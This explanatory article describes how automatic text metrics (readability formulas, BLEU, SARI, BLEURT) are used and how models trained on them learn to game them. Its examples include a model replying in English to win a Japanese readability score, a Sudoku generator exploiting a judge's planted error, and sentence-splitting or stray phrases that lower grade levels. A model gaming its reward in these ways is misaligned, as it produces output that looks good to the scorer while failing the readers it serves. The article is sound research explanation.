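# How generated text can raise readability and similarity scores while failing the task

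## Automatic scores for text and the three ways they are used

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model and asked it to translate an English passage into easily readable Japanese. The model replied in English, and a program that estimates how easy Japanese text is to read gave the reply a near-perfect score of 0.99.

Programs now write translations, summaries and simplified versions of documents, and other programs grade the results. A metric is a procedure that gives a text a number meant to reflect some quality of it. People use metrics mainly because human evaluation is slow and expensive. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues pointed out that human evaluation of machine translation could take weeks or months and required labour that could not be reused, while developers changed their systems daily and needed to know which changes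 had helped. They proposed an automatic substitute that scores a machine translation by how closely it matches a professional translator's version. The human-written text used for comparison is called the reference.

Closeness to a reference is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the actual goal. The two can diverge even when the output was not written to raise the score. A sentence usually has many correct translations that differ in word choice and order, and no single one is the standard. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, named this as the main difficulty in evaluating translations.

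### Counting measures and learned metrics

BLEU, the metric that came out of this work, measures what fraction of an output's single words and runs of two, three and four words also occur in a reference. Papineni and colleagues saw that nonsense could score well on such a count, so they included two corrections in the original metric. Against the reference "The cat is on the mat", an output that repeats "the" seven times has seven single-word matches out of seven. BLEU therefore counts a word at most as many times as it appears in any single reference, which lowers the fraction to two sevenths. A two-word output such as "of the" can also match perfectly, so BLEU penalizes outputs shorter than the references.

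An absolute score means little on its own. In a test by Papineni and colleagues, a human translator scored 0.3468 out of 1 with four reference translations per sentence and 0.2571 with two.

SARI adapts the idea to simplification, which means rewriting a text in the same language so that it is easier to read. As Zhang and Lapata (2017) explain in *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, SARI compares the output with both the references and the original sentence, and gives credit for words that were rightly added, kept or deleted. Readability formulas also count features, such as sentence length, but only in the output. They are easy to apply to any text because they need no reference or original, but for the same reason they can't measure whether the meaning survived.

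Word-overlap metrics give good paraphrases low scores. Learned metrics are meant to fix this by using a neural network trained, usually on human ratings, to score texts. BLEURT (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) takes a reference and an output and predicts the rating a person would give, after training on as few as several thousand rated examples. Other learned metrics use no reference and score a translation by comparing it only with the source text, which is called quality estimation. Learned metrics are less transparent than BLEU, because anyone can work out from BLEU's definition which changes to a sentence will raise its score, while with a neural network one has to try them.

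### Reporting, selecting, training

People use these scores in three ways. They report scores for finished outputs. They have a system write several outputs and select the one that scores best. They also train models with the score as the reward, the number that training is meant to increase.

BLEU began as a reporting tool. Papineni and colleagues used it to score three commercial systems and two human translators, and it ranked them in the same order as their human judges did. Scores can also be used to select among outputs. Zhang and Lapata describe an earlier simplification system that reranked a translation model's best few candidates by how much they differed from the complex original. In their own system, they used scores for training. A model that only imitated examples copied too much, because 73% of the words in the simple versions in their corpus of professionally simplified news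 also appeared in the source. So they trained it further on a reward that combined SARI with a measure of preserved meaning and a measure of fluency.

Models are now commonly trained on metrics. In *CAT-Translate*, Jinnai (2026) trained compact Japanese-English translation models on BLEU and MetricX-24, a quality-estimation metric. Jinnai found that MetricX-24 did little to penalize stray formatting marks or explanations added to a translation, and added separate penalties for unsuitable format and length. A company that used MetricX-24 only to report scores, not to train models, might not have needed these penalties.

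For example, suppose a city wants its flood notices in easy English and scores them with a crude formula, 20 minus the average number of words per sentence. The city's model usually writes, "Boil tap water for one minute before you drink it. The flood made the water dirty." These sentences have ten and six words, an average of eight, so the notice scores 12. If the city only reports the score, the formula's faults don't harm the notice.

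Now the city has the model write eight versions of each notice and publishes the one with the highest score. One version reads, "Boil your water. The flood made it dirty." It averages four words a sentence and wins with a score of 16, although it leaves out the instruction to boil for a minute. Still, selection can only pick from what the model already writes. If one version in ten thousand reads "Flood. Water. Boil.", which scores the maximum of 19, it will be among the eight for about one notice in 1,250.

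Training weakens that limit. Over ten thousand notices with eight versions each, the three-word version turns up about eight times, and each time training makes versions like it slightly more probable, so later batches contain more of them. Even if the three-word version doesn't appear early, training can still lead the model toward it, because each small cut in sentence length raises the score. The model may end up writing "Flood. Water. Boil." for every notice, which would raise the city's average score from 12 to 19.

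The uses are harder to separate in practice than in the example. A team that reports a score every evening and keeps whichever version of its system scored better is selecting on that score, but slowly and among whole systems.

### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

The example trains the model by reinforcement learning, without showing it a correct answer. The model produces an output, a program returns a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights so that outputs with high rewards become more probable.

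A reward of 12 is hard to use without knowing what reward is normal for the prompt. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to estimate the normal reward, and this network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs less computation. The model answers the same prompt several times (64 in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments), and the group's average reward is the baseline. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. The size of the change depends on how far an answer's reward is from the average, relative to the spread of rewards in the group. Another term penalizes the model for moving far from an earlier version of itself.

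Suppose four versions of the flood notice score 12, 12, 13 and 16, and only the two that score 12 are complete. The average is 13.25, so GRPO makes the version at 16 more likely and the other three less likely, including both complete notices. GRPO applies no absolute standard, so even in a group of eight useless answers it reinforces those with the higher scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the effect as the model becoming more like the answers marked as correct and less like the others. That description fits mathematics problems with a checkable result, but when the reward is a text metric, "correct" means only "above average on the metric".

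*OR Else* (2026) notes that the quality of the comparison within a group also depends on the group's size and the diversity of its rewards. When a model is trained on a metric, if the good answers all score about the same and a degenerate one scores much higher, the degenerate one supplies most of the training signal. The model that answered a request for Japanese in English had been trained with GRPO, with readability as one of two rewards.

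### What counts as gaming

Gaming a metric means raising the score in a way that does not serve the goal, whether or not anyone intends it. Much of the literature calls this reward hacking when it happens in training.

A higher score alone is not evidence of gaming, and neither is a drop in another metric. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) trained translation models with BLEURT as the reward. BLEU fell in three of four language pairs, most steeply in Japanese to English, from 28.81 to 20.75 (on a scale of 0 to 100). Someone looking only at BLEU would probably have called this gaming, but human judges found that the models trained on BLEURT left out less of the meaning. Their ratings of overall adequacy were mixed.

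All metrics misjudge some outputs, but this ordinary error is different from gaming. If every reference reads "economy of East Asia", for example, BLEU penalizes the equally good phrase "East Asian economy". Papineni and colleagues accepted such errors because they affect all systems alike and largely cancel out over a test set. Gaming begins when selection or training favors outputs that exploit these errors, which then no longer cancel out.

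In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) designed an experiment that shows how a scorer's error turns into gaming. They had a model complete Sudoku grids, which have a definite right answer, and rewarded it using a second network trained to classify grids as valid or invalid. Among that network's one million training examples, they planted 500 invalid grids labelled as valid. All 500 ended in the digit 7, and no other training example did. The second network was correct on 99.3% of ordinary test grids, so it would have passed most inspections as a reporting tool, but it also classified all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 as valid.

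They then trained the generator against the judge. Soon about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7, and the average reward climbed above 0.8 out of 1, while the share of valid grids stayed below 15% throughout. A generator that only imitated the examples labelled valid, including those with planted errors, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. The planted error was rare in the judge's training data but appeared in most of the output of the generator trained against it. The setting is artificial and the networks are tiny, so the percentages do not carry over to translation. The judge's accuracy figure is worth remembering because people still cite such figures to justify using a learned metric as a reward.

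In a deliberate attack, a person who knows or guesses how a scorer works writes text to fool it, as an applicant might stuff a CV with the words a screening program looks for. No one did this to the Sudoku judge. A training run may exploit the same weakness as an attacker, but it reaches that weakness by trial and small adjustments, so it can't be deterred or caught through a motive.

Tampering means that the system under evaluation alters the scorer or its inputs, for instance by rewriting the tests that check its code, whereas in gaming the scoring program runs as designed and only the text is unusual. Pang and colleagues avoid the term "reward hacking" because it covers both. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) keep the broad term but sort the cases by what the model exploits, from surface features such as length and formatting up to the tools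 and logs around the evaluation. A model that only returns text to a readability formula has no access to the formula's code, so it can game only surface features.

### Goodhart's law

The usual explanation for this is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The popular version, which is later and broader, is that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues that machine learning is especially vulnerable to this problem because training a model means making a measure the target.

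Taken literally, Goodhart's law would rule out all training on metrics, including the BLEURT training that made translations more complete. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat a proxy as the goal plus an error and examine what happens to the goal as they select cases with higher and higher proxy values. They distinguish four outcomes. The proxy may stay informative while the goal reaches its maximum. In the benign form of the law, the proxy stops correlating with the goal among the top scorers, but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the weak form, the goal levels off below its maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum.

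The outcome depends heavily on how large the errors can get. If goal and error both follow the bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, the outcome is benign. If very large errors are uncommon but far from negligible, the highest scores come mostly from errors. In the case Majka and El-Mhamdi work out, large errors also go with poor results, and the goal is lost altogether. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) had already reached a similar division from a simpler model. These results are hard to apply because, as Majka and El-Mhamdi concede, one can observe neither the goal nor the error directly in real settings.

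Other work classifies the ways a proxy can fail. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses a list of four from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. First, a proxy may correlate imperfectly with the goal, as height does with skill at basketball. Second, hard optimisation may lead outside the range where the correlation held, as happened with the three-word flood notice. Third, the proxy may share a cause with the goal without affecting it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informative answers that happen to be long, so that selecting for length yields longer answers but not better ones. Fourth, the model may actively manipulate the proxy. The 2022 paper describes its own models as too weak for that, whereas the 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues treats the manipulation of evaluators as a separate category.

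These are good descriptions after the fact, but none would have led anyone to expect a readability score for Japanese to give an English passage 0.99, because that result depends on which features the score counts.

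## Readability scores: what they count and what they cannot see

The best-known readability formula is the Reading Ease score, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948 and which Nagarajan (2026), in *CANVAS*, used to compare descriptions of artworks written by three language models:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − (1.015 × words per sentence) − (84.6 × syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text, and most texts score between 0 and 100. In 1975 researchers working for the US Navy reweighted the same two averages to give a US school grade, so here a lower number means an easier text. This is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

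Grade = (0.39 × words per sentence) + (11.8 × syllables per word) − 15.59

Both formulas use only the numbers of sentences, words and syllables in a text. Two texts with the same counts get the same score, regardless of which words they use or in what order.

A longer version of the flood notice reads: "Residents of the lower valley should boil tap water for one minute before drinking it because the flood that began on Monday damaged the pumps which clean the town's supply." It has 30 words and 43 syllables, or 1.43 syllables per word. Its grade is 11.7 for sentence length plus 16.9 for word length, minus 15.59, which comes to 13.0, roughly the first year of college.

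Adding a full stop after every tenth word turns the sentence into this: "Residents of the lower valley should boil tap water for. One minute before drinking it because the flood that began. On Monday damaged the pumps which clean the town's supply." The average sentence length drops from 30 words to ten, the syllables stay the same, and the grade falls to 5.2.

Cutting each sentence of a text into k pieces reduces the average sentence length from w words to w/k. The formula's sentence term then falls from 0.39w to 0.39w/k, which lowers the grade by 0.39w(1 − 1/k). With w = 30 and k = 3, the grade falls by 7.8 even though the words are the same.

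Word order does not affect the score. The notice still scores 13.0 with its 30 words in alphabetical order, starting "Because before began boil clean damaged". Changing "before" to "after" would have people boil their water after drinking it, but the score stays the same because both words have two syllables.

### Editing for the grade

Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, tried this on real output. They took news sentences that five systems had simplified, made six kinds of crude edit to between 10% and 100% of them, and averaged the scores over 100 random repetitions. One of the systems, Dress-Ls, came from Zhang and Lapata's work with reinforcement learning and had the best BLEU and SARI scores of the five. With every sentence edited, its scores changed like this:

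| Edit to every sentence | Grade | BLEU | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02 | 0.237 | 0.363 |
| Insert a full stop at random | 1.42 | 0.195 | 0.361 |
| Insert "the" at random | 5.19 | 0.199 | 0.362 |
| Replace the longest word with "the" | 3.62 | 0.205 | 0.362 |
| Replace a random word with a full stop | 1.44 | 0.198 | 0.360 |
| Replace a random word with "the" | 4.70 | 0.199 | 0.361 |
| Insert a full stop and replace the longest word with "the" | 0.16 | 0.171 | 0.360 |

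The last edit lowers the text from fifth grade to below first grade, but it removes the longest, and often most informative, word of every sentence. BLEU falls by more than a quarter, while SARI hardly changes. Tanprasert and Kauchak found that part of SARI gives credit for correct deletions, where Dress-Ls already scored above 0.97 and the edits made almost no difference. Inserting "the" also earned credit for correctly added words, since the reference probably contains it too, and this offset the losses on longer runs of words.

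A much lighter edit would have changed a ranking. Another system, Hybrid, had a better grade than Dress-Ls, 4.78 against 5.02. Adding a randomly placed full stop to one of every ten Dress-Ls sentences lowers its grade to 4.54 and its BLEU only to 0.233, so Dress-Ls would have led on all three metrics. A system that tends to split sentences gets the same advantage even if nobody intends it, whether it splits them well or badly.

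Tanprasert and Kauchak recommend dropping the grade as an evaluation metric and reporting its components separately, along with the share of sentences that a system splits. Their own figures show, for example, that Hybrid must have shortened sentences by deleting text, because it cut the average from 23.1 words to 12.4 without splitting any. They also caution that the small changes in BLEU and SARI don't show that those metrics are reliable, because the edits were aimed at the grade.

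Nagarajan's 2026 results support the advice about components. Descriptions by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini had nearly the same Reading Ease, 49.95 and 49.47, but Gemini usually wrote three sentences of about 19 words, while GPT-5 Mini wrote two of about 28. GPT-5 Mini's longer sentences lowered its score by about nine points relative to Gemini's, and its shorter words raised it by about the same amount.

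### jReadability and text without Japanese words

The program that gave an English reply 0.99 for readable Japanese uses jReadability, a formula for people learning Japanese as a foreign language. Lee and Hasebe, in *Readability measurement of Japanese texts based on levelled corpora*, fitted it to passages from 83 textbooks and, for the hardest level, transcripts of parliamentary debates. It has five features:

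Score = 11.724 − (0.056 × words per sentence) − (0.126 × % words of Chinese origin) − (0.042 × % native Japanese words) − (0.145 × % verbs) − (0.044 × % particles)

Particles are the short words that mark grammatical roles in a Japanese sentence. Lee and Hasebe call this last feature "auxiliary verbs", but the PyPI documentation for *jReadability*, an unofficial Python version, lists particles, as does Lim (2020). The figure in Lee and Hasebe's worked example also fits the number of particles in the passage.

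A higher score means an easier text. The six levels are each about one point wide and run from upper-advanced (0.5 to 1.4) to lower-elementary (5.5 to 6.4). The worked example is a beginner's passage of simple statements about music, ramen and cooking. It averages 8.56 words per sentence, with 9.09% words of Chinese origin, 63.64% native words, 2.60% verbs and 22.08% particles. The deductions for these measures are 0.48, 1.15, 2.67, 0.38 and 0.97 respectively, which leaves a score of 6.08, or lower-elementary.

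Every feature in the formula lowers the score. A text with no Japanese words has no words of Chinese origin, no native words and no particles. If the program that labels the words also finds no verbs, because it files English words as foreign nouns or symbols, four of the five deductions are zero and only this is left:

Score = 11.724 − (0.056 × words per sentence)

The city's original two-sentence flood notice, in English, averages eight words per sentence. Scored as Japanese, it gets 11.724 − 0.448, or 11.28, almost five points above 6.4, the top of the easiest level. An English sentence would need 95 words to score that low. Ichihara and colleagues used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 1, so 11.28 and 0.99 are not directly comparable, but both are high on their respective scales.

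The constant is this large because it offsets the final formula's deductions for native words, verbs and particles, which are common in ordinary Japanese. Lee and Hasebe compared five versions of the formula. One of the simpler ones used only sentence length and words of Chinese origin, had a constant of 6.691, and accounted for 83.9% of the variation in level. It would give the English flood notice a score of 6.04, which is still wrong but within the range of real Japanese texts. The final version accounts for 89.6% of the variation, but the features that made it more accurate on Japanese also made its error on English much larger.

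A milder form of the problem exists within Japanese. The formula subtracts points for words of Chinese origin and for native words, but not for loanwords from Western languages. Replacing Chinese-origin words with loanwords in a tenth of the text raises the score by 1.26, more than one level. The loanwords may help a learner who knows English, but it's hard to see why they would help one who doesn't.

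Lee and Hasebe write that a score outside the range of 0.5 to 6.4 means the text has characteristics that the formula cannot properly deal with. A teacher who gets 11.28 for a text can therefore ignore the number. In training, however, the score goes directly into the reward, and an out-of-range score counts as an excellent one unless someone has written a rule against it.

### TRank, a trained ranker

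For Chinese, Ichihara and colleagues measured readability with TRank, a neural network that scores texts in several languages. Mykola Trokhymovych, Indira Sen and Martin Gerlach presented it in 2024 as part of a system for scoring Wikipedia articles. People usually train a ranker on pairs of texts, one harder than the other, until it gives the harder text the higher score. TRank also gives harder texts higher scores.

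A ranker's scores have no unit and only put texts in order. Chinese translations from two models averaged −2.44 and −2.73 on TRank before any readability training, and these numbers don't correspond to a grade or a learner's level. Because the scores have no unit, there is also no published range, like jReadability's 0.5 to 6.4, outside which a score would be impossible.

A network can respond to things that a formula ignores. It processes words in sequence, so scrambling a sentence will probably change its score, though not necessarily for the worse. But we can't find TRank's weak point by working through a formula by hand, as the last few paragraphs did for jReadability. We have to test it on odd texts and look at the scores.

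Models in training have exploited both jReadability and TRank by producing text in the wrong language, but this probably works for different reasons. jReadability gives English a high score because its formula has nothing to count. TRank covers many languages, and its score for simple English may well be accurate, since simple English is easy to read. But that score doesn't show whether a Chinese reader got a Chinese translation.

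### Other languages and other programs

Like jReadability, the Flesch formulas are fitted to one language, in this case English, where common words are short. According to the PyPI documentation for another Python package, readability, the scales of its formulas are only meaningful for English. But the Flesch formulas still produce a score for any text with countable syllables, and textacy, a text analysis library, uses the English weights unless the user specifies another language.

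Applying the English Reading Ease weights to Russian can give scores that are far off. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakova and Sorokin, 2026) includes a sentence about crowded city housing and a version of it for absolute beginners. The beginners' version has 15 words and 27 syllables in five sentences, such as "The city is expensive" (translated). It scores 51.5, about the same as the English art descriptions by Gemini and GPT-5 Mini, whose sentences were six to nine times as long. The original Russian sentence has 27 words and 70 syllables, and scores about −40.

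The formula does put the two Russian texts in the right order. Even with the wrong weights, it may be usable for telling which of two versions is simpler, but anyone who reads the score as a level will be badly misled. Adjusted weights exist for some languages. According to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, the widely used textstat library supports Reading Ease for English and six other languages, including Russian but not Arabic. New weights alone would not be enough for Arabic, because its writing normally leaves out short vowels, so a program that counts syllables from the spelling will find too few.

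Even in English, the score depends on the program that calculates it. Nagarajan recomputed the Reading Ease of all 150 art descriptions with the study's archived script and got the original value for 132. The other 18 differed because of how the script split words at apostrophes. The median difference was 0.84 points, and the largest was 6.72. Switching to textstat, which counts syllables differently, raised the scores by about nine points on average, as much as cutting nine words from every sentence would.

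Both programs scored Claude 3.5 Haiku's descriptions as roughly 12 points harder than those of the other two models. Gemini and GPT-5 Mini swapped places, but the gap between them was too small to be meaningful. Readability scores are therefore safest for comparing texts scored by the same program, and least reliable as a fixed threshold, such as a rule that public notices must score at least 60.

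Japanese is written without spaces, so a program must decide where the words are before it can score a text. According to PyPI, the unofficial version of jReadability gives slightly different scores from the official website, probably because the two use different editions of the same dictionary. Scores may also be inaccurate for very short texts, as Hasebe and Lee (2015) warned in *Introducing a Readability Evaluation System for Japanese Language Education*. They fitted the formula to passages of about a thousand characters, but a translation model in training often produces one sentence at a time.

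### What the formulas were built for

One defence of readability formulas is that their makers derived them from the performance of actual readers. Flesch based his first formula, in 1943, on 376 passages from a standard reading test with eight questions each. He wanted to predict the school grade of children who could answer at least 75% of a passage's questions. For the 1975 grade-level formula, researchers tested 531 Navy personnel on 18 passages from training manuals. Tanprasert and Kauchak point out that people wrote all of these passages, mostly without errors.

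For such texts, sentence length is a good indicator of difficulty. Lee and Hasebe treat it as an indirect sign of complicated grammar, and in their data it alone accounted for 78.7% of the variation in level. People who try to explain something simply usually write shorter sentences and use more common words. The formula measures these side effects, so it works as long as they result from an effort to write clearly.

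Lee and Hasebe also tested jReadability on texts it had not been fitted to, 172 reading passages from 25 years of the official Japanese-Language Proficiency Test. All 11 passages from the easiest exam level scored as elementary, and 72 of the 78 from the hardest level scored as upper-intermediate or lower-advanced. But the formula had trouble separating the two hardest levels and scored most passages from both as upper-intermediate. This test is better evidence than the 89.6% from the fitting. Before fitting, Lee and Hasebe had dropped 388 of their 995 texts because neither the teachers who graded them nor a statistical classifier had confirmed their level, which presumably removed many of the texts that were hard to classify.

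Evidence for readability formulas is limited even for human writing. Tanprasert and Kauchak note that medical writers have relied on the Flesch-Kincaid grade for years, although no one has shown that it affects actual comprehension. The University of Tsukuba's *The Best Way to Evaluate ESL Texts for Reading Effort* reports that formulas with features based on how people process language predict second-language readers' effort better than traditional formulas.

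Still, a readability formula is a reasonable way for an editor to pick out the hardest fifty of a thousand leaflets, because it is free, gives the same answer each time and can be checked by hand. Researchers also continue to use readability scores on generated text, sometimes with a safeguard. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) use a readability score to measure how clearly a robot explains itself, but they also measure whether the explanation keeps the meaning of the longer account it is based on.

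### Training a model toward a reading level

A readability score is most likely to mislead when it is used in training, because the model is rewarded for what the score counts rather than for being easy to understand. In *Improving scholarship accessibility with reinforcement learning* (2025), Wang, Clark and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-2B, to rewrite research abstracts for the general public. They used the Automated Readability Index, which resembles the Flesch-Kincaid grade but counts characters instead of syllables. The original abstracts averaged grade 18.9, and a version of the model trained only on scientists' own plain-language summaries wrote at 15.5.

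With the index as the reward, the model's texts scored 12.6, about an end-of-high-school reading level, mainly because the model shortened its sentences from an average of 20.6 words to 16.4. Its words were hardly more common than before, and many technical terms remained. The texts often broke off unfinished. Training was also unstable and tended to collapse, so the 12.6 comes from a copy of the model saved before it collapsed.

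The team then replaced the index with two separate rewards, one for short sentences and a stronger one for words that are frequent in Wikipedia. The best model trained this way scored 12.5 on the index. Its sentences were somewhat longer than those of the index-trained model, at 17.7 words, but its words were about 1.6 times as common as those of the model that had only imitated summaries. The two trained models have nearly the same index score, but a reader who doesn't know the jargon would get much more from the one trained with separate rewards.

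The new reward also had a loophole. Some outputs ended in stray phrases such as "(show more)" or "All rights reserved", and these became more frequent as training went on. Such phrases can raise the reward by shortening the average sentence. In a text of five 20-word sentences, adding "All rights reserved." cuts the average to 17.2 words, which alone lowers the Flesch-Kincaid grade by 1.1. Wang, Clark and colleagues chose which version of the model to report partly by looking for the point just before quality declined. They found no invented facts in the ten abstracts per model that they checked by hand. The harm at that stage was therefore small, but a person had to decide when to stop.

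Mustakova and Sorokin's Russian study shows more clearly what a text can lose when a model rewrites it to a reading level. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model from Yandex to rewrite difficult texts for learners at three levels of the Common European Framework of Reference, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2. The model wrote up to seven versions of each text, and a neural network estimated each version's level, with an average error of half a level. They chose the preferred and rejected versions using only these estimates, so the selection did not measure whether a version kept the original meaning. For A1, they preferred the version with the lowest difficulty score. Training then made the model more likely to produce the preferred versions and less likely to produce the rejected ones.

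According to the scorer, the trained model hit the requested level in 87.15% of 2,256 rewrites. It hit A1 every time, up from 57% for educational texts and 9% for science news before training. Three native speakers rated 60 of the rewrites from 1 to 5. At the two higher levels, A2 and B1, most average ratings for fluency and preserved content were above 4.7. Ratings were lowest at A1, despite its perfect automatic score. Fluency there averaged 3.08 on educational texts and 3.30 on science news, and preserved content averaged 3.53 on both.

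The passage about city housing illustrates the ratings. In the original, land is so expensive that landlords build close together, and the windows of the cheaper flats look onto dark, treeless courtyards. The A2 version keeps the price of land and connects it to the crowding. The A1 version calls the city itself expensive, gives no reason why the houses stand close together, and omits the cheaper flats. In another example, 500 photographs become "many photos".

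The texts became simpler by other measures as well as the scorer's estimate. A separate annotator judged that 45 of the 60 matched the grammar of the requested level, and the share of words outside the official vocabulary lists fell sharply. Mustakova and Sorokin acknowledge that using one scorer for both training and grading may have inflated the 87.15%. It is unclear how much of the loss at A1 was due to the training. A human teacher would also have to leave things out, because a beginner's vocabulary can't express everything in a science article, but the study has no ratings of human-written A1 versions to compare with.

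## Learned similarity scores: how BLEURT works and where it fails

Like TRank, BLEURT is a neural network, with no formula that researchers could inspect for weak points. They have instead looked for them by studying how its developers trained it and by testing it on strange texts.

### From two sentences to one number

Sellam and colleagues built BLEURT on BERT, a language model that Google had trained to fill gaps in sentences. The reference and the output enter BERT together, as one sequence. For each word or part of a word, BERT produces a list of numbers that depends on everything else in the sequence, so the numbers for "water" in the output can reflect whether the reference also mentions water. BERT produces one more list for a marker that stands for the whole pair. This list is the summary vector. In the larger version of BLEURT it has 1,024 entries, v₁ to v₁₀₂₄, and a weighted sum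 turns them into a score:

Score = b + (w₁ × v₁) + (w₂ × v₂) + … + (w₁₀₂₄ × v₁₀₂₄)

jReadability has the same form, with five features and five weights. But a person can count jReadability's features, such as the percentage of verbs, while the entries of the summary vector have no names. Training sets the weights, the constant b and the numbers inside BERT that produce the entries.

BLEURT's design does not force the score to depend on the reference. BLEU gives zero to any output that shares no words with the reference, however fluent it is. In BLEURT, the reference affects the score only in ways the network learned in training. If the network can predict human ratings fairly well from the output alone, the reference may have little effect.

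The simplest way to train such a network is to show it pairs that people have rated and reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the human rating. The ratings come from WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems. Google Research's *Evaluating Natural Language Generation with BLEURT* calls this approach brittle. Accuracy is likely to drop when the metric scores texts from another field, or translations that are better than the ones people rated.

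Sellam and colleagues therefore added a training stage before the one that uses the ratings. They made about 6.5 million altered versions of 1.8 million Wikipedia passages, using three methods. The examples here alter the flood notice's sentence "Boil tap water for one minute before you drink it". In the first method, BERT fills in blanked-out words, which might give "Boil tap water for one hour before you drink it". In the second, a program translates the sentence into another language and back, which might give "Let tap water boil for a minute before drinking". The third drops words at random, which might give "Boil water one before drink".

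Because no person had rated these pairs, the network learned to predict nine other signals about each pair from the summary vector. These signals included the pair's BLEU score, its BERTScore (which compares BERT's vectors for the words instead of the words themselves), and another model's estimate of whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it. Sellam and colleagues then trained the network on human ratings.

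### What the training left out

BLEURT's developers had good reasons to expect it to be robust. They could not know what future systems would write, so they tried to include a wide range of differences between paired training sentences. They dropped words from some sentences to prepare the network for defective outputs, such as empty or cut-off sentences. BLEURT's scores had an average correlation of 0.818 with the 2017 WMT human ratings, compared with 0.475 for BLEU.

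"BLEURT: Learning Robust Metrics for Text Generation" also tests what happens when translations improve, by training BLEURT on poorly rated translations and testing it on highly rated ones, with the gap widened in steps. Without the Wikipedia pretraining stage, BLEURT soon agreed with human raters less well than BLEU did. With it, BLEURT stayed ahead of the older metrics except in the most extreme case, when only 11.9% of the 5,344 training examples remained.

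This is solid evidence of robustness to better translations, but all the texts in these experiments were related to their references. Each artificial pair consisted of a sentence and an altered copy, and each rated output came from a system built to translate the source. As far as the published descriptions show, the training did not deliberately include fluent sentences about a different subject, fluent answers in the wrong language, or text from a model trained to raise BLEURT's score.

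In such data, a fluent output is nearly always about the right subject, so a network can do well by rewarding fluency. The ratings probably encouraged this. WMT asked people whether an output expressed the meaning of the reference, but according to Google Research's documentation for BLEURT, their answers correlated closely with fluency.

### BLEURT-20

The original BLEURT scored only English. Sellam, Pu and colleagues (2020) extended it to other languages in *Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English*. They started from a BERT model trained on many languages and tuned it directly on all available ratings. They left out the training stage that used damaged sentences because early experiments with it in other languages had been inconclusive. The resulting metric could usually also score languages it had no ratings for, provided the underlying model had been trained on text in them.

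In *Learning Compact Metrics for MT*, Pu, Chung and colleagues (2021) replaced BERT with RemBERT, a larger model trained on text in 104 languages. They trained the metric on human ratings covering 12 languages, heavily weighted towards English and excluding Japanese. The metric still agreed with human raters better on translations from English into Japanese (0.617, where 1 is perfect agreement) than into German or Chinese (0.459 for both), although it had trained on German and Chinese ratings. The figures for each language come from different sets of translations, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they show no sign that the lack of Japanese ratings hurt the metric's performance on Japanese.

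This work led to BLEURT-20, which Google released in 2021 and still recommends. *BLEURT Checkpoints*, the project's guide to its versions, lists the training data as about 430,000 rated pairs and about 160,000 artificial ones. The artificial pairs are either "perfect", where the output is a copy of the reference, or "catastrophic", where it is a string of randomly chosen words or word fragments. Scores run roughly from 0, for a random output, to 1, for a perfect one.

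The guide mentions no Wikipedia stage for BLEURT-20, so the original paper's robustness tests do not carry over to it. The catastrophic pairs are only a partial substitute, because they train the network to give gibberish a low score but do not cover well-formed sentences about the wrong subject.

### Training translators to maximise each metric

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, looked for weaknesses in metrics by using them as training targets. They first trained ordinary translation models in six directions, to and from English for German, Chinese and Finnish. Then they continued training each model on one metric at a time and tracked the other metrics.

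The method they used for the second stage is minimum risk training. For each source sentence, the model proposes several candidate translations, 12 in this case. Each candidate has a probability under the model and a loss, which is lower the better the metric scores it. The risk is the average loss, weighted by the probabilities:

Risk = Σ P(candidate | source) × loss(candidate, reference)

Suppose a model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and BLEURT scores them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. If the loss is 1 minus the score, the risk is (0.5 × 0.4) + (0.3 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.1), or 0.31. Training lowers the risk by moving probability towards the third candidate. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, for example, the risk is 0.20. Like GRPO, the method makes a candidate more likely if it scores better than the model's average for the same source sentence, whether or not it is a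 good translation.

The table shows how much four metrics changed when Yan and colleagues trained on BLEURT-20, measured at the point where BLEURT was highest. A fall of more than 100% means a score went from positive to negative. COMET is another learned metric, which uses the source sentence as well as the reference.

| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0% | −100.0% | −107.5% | −435.0% |
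| English to Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | −95.1% | −349.4% |
| English to Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | −21.4% | −8.0% |
| German to English | +0.4% | −1.3% | −0.5% | +2.6% |
| Chinese to English | +1.7% | −7.1% | −0.8% | +12.0% |
| Finnish to English | +0.3% | −3.7% | −0.6% | +1.0% |

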